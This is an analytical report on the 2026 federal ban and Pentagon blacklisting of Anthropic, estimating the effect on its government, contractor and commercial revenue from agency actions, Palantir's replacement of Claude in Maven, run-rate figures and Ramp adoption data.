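The ban came in the seventh month of this trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that, of 13 civilian agencies that responded to the ban, eight had issued final orders and five had taken only interim steps.

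| Agency | What it did in late February or early March | Status in the August ruling |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Claude on its USAi platform | Final order |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Final order |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic | Final order |
| Treasury | Ended all use | Final order |
| Department of Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools | Final order |
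| Department of Energy | Paused nuclear security work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders | Final order |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude, then prohibited it | Final order |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Ended all use | Final order |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude | Interim step |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | Interim step |
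| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to make Claude inaccessible | Interim step |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Interim step |
| Department of Commerce | Removed Claude from several offices' systems | Interim step |

If all 13 had been using only the dollar offer, Anthropic would have lost $13 in revenue and saved the cost of running Claude for them.

Some agencies probably paid more. *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported the Treasury's exit but not the value of its contracts. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency sent its stop-work orders to Anthropic itself, which suggests that it was paying the company. Anthropic had announced in July 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for that agency, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff, but the announcement gave no price.

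The Congressional Research Service noted that GSA had also removed Anthropic from its multiple award schedule, the catalogue other agencies buy from. Claude was off the schedule for about five weeks, until 3 April.

It is much better documented which agencies stopped using Anthropic's models than which resumed. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA was using a new Anthropic model by about mid-April, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies do the same. Those agencies did not have to resume, and an official who expected another presidential order had good reason to let the trial expire in August rather than ask for money to continue it.

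### Ramasamy's forecast and the prospectus

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the San Francisco court in March that the company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026. He predicted an immediate loss of more than $150 million from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard. If defence contractors also cut ties, he thought the whole $500 million could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether".

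| Federal business | Amount | Share of the $14 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Money obligated when the Pentagon agreement was signed | $2 million | 0.01% |
| Most the Pentagon agreement could pay in an average year | $100 million | 0.7% |
| Ramasamy's immediate loss | Over $150 million a year | 1.1% |
| Public-sector revenue Ramasamy expected in 2026 | Over $500 million a year | 3.6% |

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus put the share of annual revenue from contracts with government agencies lower, at less than 1 percent, according to a photo caption in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The caption does not give the year. If it was 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion, agencies paid the company less than $46 million, and Ramasamy was expecting public-sector business to reach more than ten times that amount.

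That is more plausible given that he also reported that the public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. If it rose from $30 million to $120 million, for example, almost none of the increase would appear in Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the run rate would have to roughly quadruple again to reach $500 million.

The two figures probably also count different customers. Ramasamy's total seems to include sales through contractors such as Palantir, since he thought it could disappear if contractors left. The prospectus figure covers contracts with agencies. This difference may also explain why Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said that "hundreds of millions" of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone was at risk.

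If the 1 percent figure includes part of 2026, it is weaker evidence that the ban did little harm. The government's share would leave out sales that the ban prevented, and Anthropic's other revenue was growing very quickly. One percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $47 million, about as much as 1 percent for all of 2025. Federal sales could have grown a great deal and still stayed under 1 percent of revenue.

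The prospectus figure is a better estimate of the income Anthropic already had, while Ramasamy's also includes contracts it expected. If all the Pentagon business he said was at risk, worth $150 million a year, had otherwise run from March to December, Anthropic would have lost about $125 million in 2026. But some of the expected contracts might have started late or not at all, so the direct loss for the year was probably between the low tens of millions and about $125 million, or less than 1 percent of the February run rate.

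### The Pentagon finds other suppliers

Before the ban, the Pentagon did not think it could replace Claude quickly. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official admitting that for specialised government work "the other model companies are just behind". Curry reported in March that OpenAI and xAI had both signed contracts with the Pentagon after the split, and that it was exploring their models, GPT and Grok.

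By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic was not one of the companies. Those chosen included SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, and Reflection AI, which SiliconANGLE (2026) noted was two years old and had yet to announce a commercial product.

On 15 June the Pentagon posted on X that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", as Roytburg reported. The department made this claim during a public quarrel and counted workflows, which may differ enormously in size. It may also have moved the easy ones first. Still, replacing most of them in three and a half months is much faster than the official's February comment suggested.

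Up to a third of the workflows still used Claude in June, but that probably earned Anthropic very little, because in March the company had promised to keep supplying its models "at nominal cost" for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch.

Losing its head start may cost Anthropic more. Anthropic described itself in 2024 as the first company to put a leading AI model on classified government networks. It had also gone through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret facility clearance. Competitors were bound to catch up eventually, but the dispute gave the Pentagon an urgent reason to help them. If Anthropic were allowed back, it would compete with at least eight approved suppliers for work that had mostly been its own.

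### Future federal sales

Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic had projected its public-sector business to grow to "multiple billions" within five years. If he meant at least $2 billion a year, sales would have to grow about 32 percent annually from the $500 million expected in 2026, which is slow by Anthropic's standards. If he meant the total over five years, sales of $500 million a year would be enough without any growth.

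IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* put the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, about 17 times the 2024 level. A 2 percent share would have been worth $1.8 billion. But potential value includes contract ceilings like the one in Anthropic's own agreement, so actual spending could be far lower and could take many years.

Much of this business was also out of Anthropic's reach before the ban, because the company would not sign the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth had required since January. Without the blacklist, it could still have sold to civilian agencies and perhaps kept its existing Pentagon work for a while, but it would have struggled to win new Pentagon contracts. Ramasamy's projection therefore overstates the revenue lost to the blacklist, because part of the projected revenue depended on the Pentagon accepting Anthropic's two limits or Anthropic giving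 them up.

Officials remained interested in Anthropic's best technology. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find and fix software weaknesses. It briefed several agencies on Mythos before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had also started using Mythos, although the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the Section 4713 designation was in force. The NSA may have had an exemption, since TBR mentions a Reuters report that the Pentagon allowed exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

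Interest in Mythos shows that demand for Claude continued despite the dispute, but it brought in little money at first. Anthropic told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers".

By September the administration was openly divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, told Axios on the sidelines of a G20 meeting, "We trust Anthropic." He added that the company had done what officials asked and was "back on the right side". The next day, Pentagon official Emil Michael replied that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

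The Pentagon, which Michael represented, accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value of federal AI contracts in 2026, by IBM's count. All other agencies combined, including Lutnick's, accounted for about $1 billion.

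## Whether Palantir and other contractors dropped Claude

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, estimated in March 2026 that the company could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from businesses that depended on Pentagon money. Palantir, which had brought Claude onto the military's classified networks, removed it from its military software over the following months but was still working with Anthropic at the end of October. Lockheed Martin and several defence start-ups also said they were moving away from Claude, though there is little evidence of how much they reduced their use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which probably mattered much more to Anthropic's sales, kept Claude for everything except their Pentagon work.

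### Claude inside the Maven system

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help the military analyse intelligence and find targets. It used Claude to analyse this data, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Two people familiar with the system, cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), said developers had also used Anthropic's coding tool to build some of Maven's workflows and prompts (written instructions for a model). One of them said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

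Claude did not control any weapons. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, compared it to a chatbot sitting on top of the military's existing software.

The Pentagon still relied heavily on Claude. In February, it was the only model available on the military's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were limited to unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). On 5 March, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude was key to its preparations for the American and Israeli strike on Iran.

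Palantir had a lot to lose by defying the Pentagon. Its Maven contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, Reuters reported. US government contracts had brought in about 42 percent of its nearly $4.5 billion in revenue the year before, or about $1.9 billion, according to The Information's *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision*. Even before the ban, Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reported that officials were making vague threats to bar subcontractors such as Palantir from using Claude. Of all large companies, Palantir should have been the most likely to cut off Anthropic completely to protect its government business.

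### How long the replacement took

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Adapting prompts and getting security approval are harder. A prompt that works well with Claude may produce worse results with GPT or Grok, so engineers have to test and often rewrite it. Any new model also has to pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

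The people using Maven had to adjust too. They had learned by trial and error where Claude tended to go wrong. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had little sympathy for Anthropic at first. On 3 March, without naming Anthropic, he told a defence technology conference that AI companies that both threaten white-collar jobs and "screw the military" could bring about "the nationalization of our technology". Ten days later, he told Fortune (2026) that he was "totally in favor" of domestic terms of engagement for AI, which is close to one of Anthropic's concerns.

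Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic "effective immediately". Two weeks later, on 12 March, Palantir CEO Alex Karp told CNBC that the Pentagon was planning to phase out Anthropic but that "currently, it's not phased out" (TradingPedia, 2026). He added that Palantir's products were still integrated with Anthropic and would "probably be integrated with other large language models" in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

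The Pentagon did not punish Palantir for this. Although Maven still used Claude, the Pentagon reportedly decided later in March to make it a program of record, a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt a system. Palantir could probably wait much longer than a small supplier of drone parts could have, because Maven made Palantir and the Pentagon equally dependent on each other.

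On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. A week later, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, including all of the Maven and Palantir work "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Michael expected to finish by the end of September.

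If Michael was right, Palantir replaced Claude in Maven between late March and the middle of the summer, within about five months of the ban. The rest of the Pentagon took longer. A tenth of the classified work still used Anthropic's models more than a week after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline of 1 September.

On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon, "It's already been replaced." He said the change had no operational impact and that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

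Michael and Sankar agree that Palantir finished replacing Claude, and both were in a position to know. Their accounts of how well the switch went are less reliable. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster, but he had led the department's side of the dispute. Sankar said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, which gave him a reason to describe the switch as painless.

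One official was less positive about the Pentagon's own GenAI.mil platform, which is separate from Maven. The official, who paid for Claude personally, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform's missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, more than its models.

### What Palantir kept

On 29 October, the technology newsletter Stratechery published an interview in which Palantir CTO Sankar said the company had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute. *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't regret it. We still work with Anthropic." Palantir lets its commercial customers choose which models they use.

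Palantir therefore did roughly what the narrow reading required. It stopped using Claude for Pentagon work but kept its relationship with Anthropic for other work. This is evidence against Rao's highest figure, a 100 percent loss, at the contractor where it seemed most likely. It does not rule out a 50 percent loss, because Palantir's spending on Claude is not public. If most of that spending was for Maven and other military systems, Anthropic could have lost well over half of it.

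Even a total loss would probably have been small compared with Anthropic's run rate of $14 billion in February. The Maven-related contracts were worth up to $1 billion, and most of that was for Palantir's own software and staff. If 5 percent of the $1 billion had gone to Anthropic over five years, for example, the loss would have been $10 million a year.

### Arms makers and defence start-ups

In the best-known announcement, Lockheed Martin said on 3 March that it would follow the direction of the president and the Pentagon. It said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single language model supplier for any part of its work. Haider (2026), in *Lockheed Pledges To Ax Anthropic's Claude AI After Trump Ban*, described the announcement as a pledge to remove Claude from the company's operations.

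Lockheed promised only to follow the government's direction, and gave no date for removing Claude and no figure for its spending on it. By the end of March, Judge Lin had blocked most of that direction. Lockheed probably did stop using Claude on Pentagon contracts, since one of the two designations remained in force. Because the American government is by far Lockheed's largest customer, even a narrow reading of that designation would have covered much of its work.

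There is even less evidence about the other large arms makers. Lawyers told Reuters in early March that they expected contractors like Lockheed to remove Anthropic's tools. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, supported the blacklist and said he would have been more forceful. But his opinion does not show that Anduril ever used Claude or stopped using it. The same article estimated that the designation had left hundreds of companies in limbo.

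Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that, within days of the ban, some defence technology companies told their employees to stop using Claude. Alexander Harstrick of the investment firm J2 Ventures said that ten of its start-ups working with the Pentagon had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it.

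Harstrick's words, often cited as a sign of panic, applied only to "defense use cases." He did not say that the ten companies had stopped using Claude altogether, and in early March they were still looking for replacements. They were also small customers. If each had been spending $1 million a year, a high estimate for a start-up, and all ten had left, Anthropic would have lost $10 million a year, or 0.07 percent of its February run rate.

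| Company | What it did about Pentagon work | Strength of the evidence | Its other dealings with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Replaced Claude in Maven | Pentagon official and Palantir executive both called it finished | Continued in late October |
| Lockheed Martin | Said it would follow the government's direction | Announcement only | Unclear |
| Ten J2 Ventures companies | Began replacing Claude | Their investor's account, early March | Unclear |
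| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Excluded it from sales of Claude | Companies' stated policy | Continued |

Other AI companies hoped to profit from the change. Federal Times (2026) reported in April that generals and investors were calling small defence AI firms such as Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI. The calls were mostly enquiries about possible contracts, but they gave contractors and the Pentagon more alternatives to Claude.

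Many contractors were already using several AI suppliers. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department* described an analysis of advertisements on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, which found that the large companies that assemble computer systems for the government generally hired people who could use more than one model. Leidos, for instance, placed 1,225 advertisements between 2022 and 2026 for people with experience of Google's AI tools, and 51 for people with experience of OpenAI's. Job advertisements are a poor guide to what a company did after February 2026, but they suggest that contractors like Leidos could drop any one model fairly easily.

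### Why a contractor might drop Claude entirely

Banning Claude throughout the company is often cheaper for a contractor than separating its Pentagon work from everything else. Suppose 150 of a software company's 200 programmers spend some of their time on a Pentagon contract. To keep Claude for civilian work, the company would have to record who used it and on which project, and prevent code written with Claude from being copied into the Pentagon's version of the product. Only the other 50 programmers could use Claude without these precautions, and the company might decide that they could manage with a rival model.

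The company also has to certify that it has complied. Mayer Brown advised contractors to list their uses of Claude, partly so that they could complete compliance certifications. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim to the government can owe three times the resulting loss under the False Claims Act. An executive can be much more confident signing a statement that nobody in the company uses Claude than one that depends on 150 people having followed a rule.

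Pressure to drop Claude can also come from other companies. Small firms often work for a larger contractor rather than directly for the Pentagon, and the law firm Mayer Brown expected some larger contractors to tell their suppliers not to use Claude. It also suggested that companies document their switching costs, because they might be able to recover some of the money from the government, which would make leaving Claude even cheaper.

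The remaining reason is fear of annoying the customer. In February a senior Pentagon official told Axios that the department was "dead serious" about cutting off Anthropic and making its own vendors do the same. dev.ua's *After Trump's hysteria, Anthropic will lose cooperation with Lockheed Martin*, summarising Reuters, said defence companies were adapting quickly to the administration's wishes so they could stay in favour and keep winning orders. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said firms were "already taking steps to cleanse their supply chains".

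Contractors might drop Claude even if they expected Anthropic to win in court. Suppose a contractor earns $50 million a year in profit from the Pentagon, and Claude is worth $1 million a year more to it than the next best model. By a rough calculation, the contractor is better off dropping Claude if keeping it for civilian work adds more than a 2 percent chance of losing the Pentagon's business. If the contractor earns only $2 million a year from the Pentagon, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

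Federal agencies reportedly told two companies directly to stop using Claude, without any legal basis for the instruction. The two companies may be among the three government contractors that Paul Smith, Anthropic's commercial chief, mentioned to the court. Companies in this position can sue or complain, but most would probably comply rather than challenge their own customer over software they can replace. The reports do not show that agencies gave such instructions widely.

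### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply the Pentagon, so Hegseth's order, as written, applied to them. They decided to keep selling Claude to their other customers, except for Pentagon work.

This decision was probably worth more to Anthropic than the decisions of all the arms makers combined. Many businesses buy Claude through one of the three companies' cloud services because they already keep their data and pay their bills there. If Amazon had withdrawn Claude, customers with no connection to the military, such as hospitals and shops, could have suddenly lost access to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of Anthropic's February run rate came through the three clouds. Withdrawing Claude from all three would have put $3.5 billion a year at risk, though some customers would have switched to buying directly from Anthropic.

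*A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times article, reported that experts thought the designation could not stop contractors from investing in Anthropic. Amazon and Google could therefore keep their large stakes in the company as well as their sales.

The three companies had more to gain from keeping Claude than from dropping it, which might not be true of a small contractor. They earned money from selling Claude, and the Pentagon accounted for a small part of their business. They already ran separate services for the government, so they could separate their Pentagon customers from the rest more easily than most contractors could. The Pentagon would also have found it very hard to do without all three.

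Microsoft also sided with Anthropic on part of the original disagreement. In its March brief to the San Francisco court, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI should not conduct mass surveillance of Americans or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war".

The three cloud companies that kept selling Claude do not seem to have lost military work because of it. The Pentagon included all three in the classified-network agreements it made on 1 May, according to DW. By then Lin had blocked Hegseth's order, so the Pentagon could not lawfully have refused them for selling Claude to civilians, though officials could still have found some other reason to leave them out. Other contractors could see that the three companies had kept selling Claude for two months and then won new military work.

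### After the August and September rulings

Palantir had already replaced Claude in Maven when Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) still presented the ruling as good news for Palantir and the Maven programme. Two weeks after the ruling, Michael described how the Pentagon would remove the last of Anthropic's models.

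No contractor is known to have announced a return to Claude after the August ruling. Most had little work they could move back, because the Section 4713 designation still barred Claude from the Pentagon work they had moved. Companies that had also banned Claude from their civilian offices could bring it back, but by then they had paid for a replacement and retrained their staff. They might also have wanted to wait for the appeals court in Washington to rule.

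That court upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon, but it left the restrictions on contractors unchanged, and there is no sign that it led to a second round of departures. More than a month after the ruling, Sankar said that Palantir still worked with Anthropic.

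## Whether commercial customers left

Anthropic earned more than three and a half times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first, so its commercial customers did not leave in large numbers. But it might have earned more without the federal ban and the blacklist. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, had forecast that the measures could cost billions of dollars. Sales grew so fast that a loss of that size would be hard to see in the company's accounts.

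### The revenue record

Most of the run-rate figures come from Anthropic itself. On 6 April, when it announced a computing deal with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic (2026) said its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. On 28 May, it reported that the figure had crossed $47 billion earlier that month. The July figure comes from an unnamed person who told Reuters that the run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of the month and that the company had shared this with investors, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). The October figure is an estimate from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

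| Date | Run-rate revenue | Average growth per 30 days since the previous figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | – | Anthropic |
| 12 February | $14 billion | 36% | Anthropic |
| 6 April | Over $30 billion | 54% | Anthropic |
| Mid-May (exact day not given) | Over $47 billion | 41% | Anthropic |
| End of July | Over $65 billion | 13% | Unnamed person, to Reuters |
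| End of October | $80 billion | 7% | Sacra's estimate |

The April figure is the most useful for judging the ban's effect. If Anthropic based it on the 28 days before the announcement, it covers sales from 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, to 5 April. The Hegseth directive and the other measures were all in force for 17 of those days. The run rate had been about $19 billion at the start of March, so it rose by more than half in the weeks when customers had most reason to worry. Anthropic also said the number of customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled since February, to more than 1,000.

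Some people distrusted these numbers because they came from the company. Willison (2026) replied that Anthropic had published them while raising money, and that lying to investors would be securities fraud. One unusual month can still distort a run rate. Willison repeated a consultant's story, first reported by Axios, of a client that spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. That month's spending would add $6 billion to an annualized run rate.

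Anthropic reported its actual third-quarter sales in its amended registration document, the *S-1/A-1* of 2 November. Revenue was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the previous three months, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so the leaked July run rate of $65 billion was realistic.

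### What sales would have been without the ban

A company can grow fast and still lose sales to a government ban. Suppose a company sold $10 billion of software one year and would have sold $35 billion the next, but a ban drove away $5 billion of that. Its accounts would show that sales tripled to $30 billion, but not that they would have reached $35 billion without the ban.

Anthropic's case is harder still because it grew so much faster. If the government's actions had cost it $2 billion in revenue by the end of September, the low end of Rao's forecast, its revenue without them would have been $35.2 billion instead of $33.2 billion, or about 14 times the previous year's instead of 13. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic's sales in February accurately enough to detect that difference.

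Extending the earlier trend gives a crude estimate of what Anthropic's revenue run rate would have been without the ban. Between the end of 2025 and 12 February, the run rate grew by about 1 percent a day. At that pace it would have reached $24 billion on 6 April, when it was actually over $30 billion; $36 billion in mid-May, when it was $47 billion; and $79 billion at the end of July, when it was $65 billion. Anthropic was well ahead of its old trend in the spring and fell behind it only in the summer, months after Judge Lin had blocked most of the measures.

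Six weeks of growth is evidence against a sudden loss of customers, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the year. A company that kept growing 1 percent a day would be about 40 times as large a year later. Anthropic was also improving its products, and its growth might have accelerated even more in the spring without the ban and blacklisting.

### Businesses choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI

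OpenAI is a better comparison because it sold similar products in the same booming market but had an agreement with the Pentagon rather than a dispute. A company nervous about Claude could easily have moved to ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Ramp, the corporate card company, publishes a monthly index of the share of its American business customers that pay each AI supplier. In January, before the ban, Anthropic's share rose from 16.7 to 19.5 percent, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). In March it rose from 24.4 to 30.6 percent, which Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) called a record monthly gain. OpenAI's share hardly changed in March and fell in April, when Anthropic passed it for the first time, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

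| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | About 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July | Nearly 44% | Nearly 40% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The July figures come from *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian article by Сизов on Ramp's data. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

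Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off" and that this made the government's threat less credible. That seems right for the ordinary companies in its index. If fear of the blacklist had been common among them, OpenAI should have gained customers at Anthropic's expense in March, but the opposite happened. The dispute may not have caused Anthropic's rise either, since the February gain was a record at the time and most of it came before the ban.

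The index is much less informative about the customers Rao was worried about. As The Decoder noted, it measures how many companies pay a supplier, but not how much they spend. The financial technology company that halved its $10 million contract would count as a customer both before and after. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses provided 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic received, so the loss of a few heavy users could outweigh the gain of thousands of small ones. Technology firms are overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and many large companies pay through other systems, so defence contractors and big banks could have cut back without much effect on the index.

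### Customers who left and customers who signed

There is little direct evidence about individual customers. In March, Anthropic's executives told the court about stalled and shortened deals but did not name the companies involved, so outsiders cannot check whether those companies signed later. Paul Smith, the commercial chief, sounded more cheerful by early April. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic tops $30 billion run rate, seals deal with Broadcom* reports that he told Bloomberg some customers respected that Anthropic "demonstrates its principles" in its dealings with the government. He was promoting the company then, whereas in March he had been supporting its lawsuit.

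One named customer, the contract-review software maker Spellbook, switched much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a November Forbes report that Sacra cited. It did not switch because of the ban or the blacklisting.

Anthropic's accounts contain better evidence about customers as a group. Sacra put Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent. This measure is what a company's customers from a year earlier spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then, with any that have left counted as zero. At 900 percent, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

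Customers can leave even when the figure is this high. Suppose 100 customers each spent $1 million in the first year. At 900 percent, they would spend a total of $900 million in the second. If 20 of them had left, the other 80 could reach the same total by spending an average of $11.25 million each.

Anthropic also had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. So by the summer customers were committing to more future spending, although Smith had complained that frightened customers were demanding the right to cancel. But the commitments were still smaller than one quarter's revenue, and 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from usage charges, which customers can often cut at will.

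The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue over those nine months, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If one of them had left in March, that loss alone could have approached the low end of Rao's forecast. None of the published figures suggests that this happened. Anthropic's growth did not depend on those five either, because its other customers paid about $13.4 billion in the third quarter, more than the company's entire revenue in the second.

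New agreements with large companies are harder to value. Apparently that spring, Anthropic announced an alliance with the accounting firm KPMG that made Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. KPMG, which has many corporate clients, was evidently willing to be publicly associated with Anthropic, but the number of employees who may use Claude is weak evidence of how much the firm will pay.

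By October, Anthropic was still describing the damage as a possibility. It said in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A loss is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. Presenting a known loss as merely possible can mislead investors, so the wording suggests that Anthropic had not identified a material one. It could still have had smaller losses, since the company might reasonably have considered a few hundred million dollars, about 1 percent of nine-month revenue, immaterial.

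### Whether scarce computing capacity hid the losses

Anthropic could lose customers without losing much revenue if it was already short of computing power. Suppose it can serve $5 billion of demand in a quarter and customers want $6 billion worth. If the blacklist drives away $800 million of that demand, Anthropic still sells $5 billion worth, because other customers use the freed capacity. Losing $1.5 billion of demand would reduce revenue by only $500 million.

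Good evidence suggests that Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the spring. Ramp reported frequent outages and usage limits in the weeks before its May update, and expected a computing deal with SpaceX to relieve them. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom would not provide new capacity until 2027. A shortage would help explain why sales kept rising even though more than 100 enterprise customers expressed doubts in March.

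A computer shortage would also make the strong revenue figures less reassuring, because sales would depend partly on how many computers Anthropic could get. Demand could weaken for some time before revenue did. If businesses were still avoiding Anthropic because of the blacklist, the effect might not show in revenue until the company had computers to spare.

But capacity was not completely fixed. Anthropic normally books computing power 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). In the third quarter, demand exceeded its plans, and it spent about $5 billion on computing power at short notice and at higher prices. With fewer customers, it could have bought less of this more expensive computing power, so losing a customer that summer would have reduced profit by less than revenue.

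The replacement argument is also weaker for customers who had committed to several years of spending. A new user who pays by the month can use the same computing capacity, but Anthropic cannot count on that income when it signs a ten-year data centre lease.

### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets larger, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

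The blacklist could in principle have had a delayed effect, because some customers that decided to leave in March may have finished leaving only in the summer, as Palantir did with its Maven system. But the slowdown had several other likely causes.

Anthropic mentioned lower prices, and Nolan reported that new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without that reduction, growth would have been about 52 percent instead of 47, so price cuts explain very little of the fall in growth from 144 percent.

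Weaker products and stronger rivals probably explain more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that users had disliked three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. In August remarks quoted in the Ukrainian article, Kharazian said developers were increasingly choosing another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and the rules on storing customers' data. Anthropic had to keep Fable users' data for 30 days.

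Ramp's index fits this account. After months of rapid gains, Anthropic's share of businesses was nearly 44 percent in July and about 44 percent in September. Kharazian found that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in this part of the market during the quarter. A general fall in demand for AI would not explain why Anthropic's growth slowed while its closest rival's sped up.

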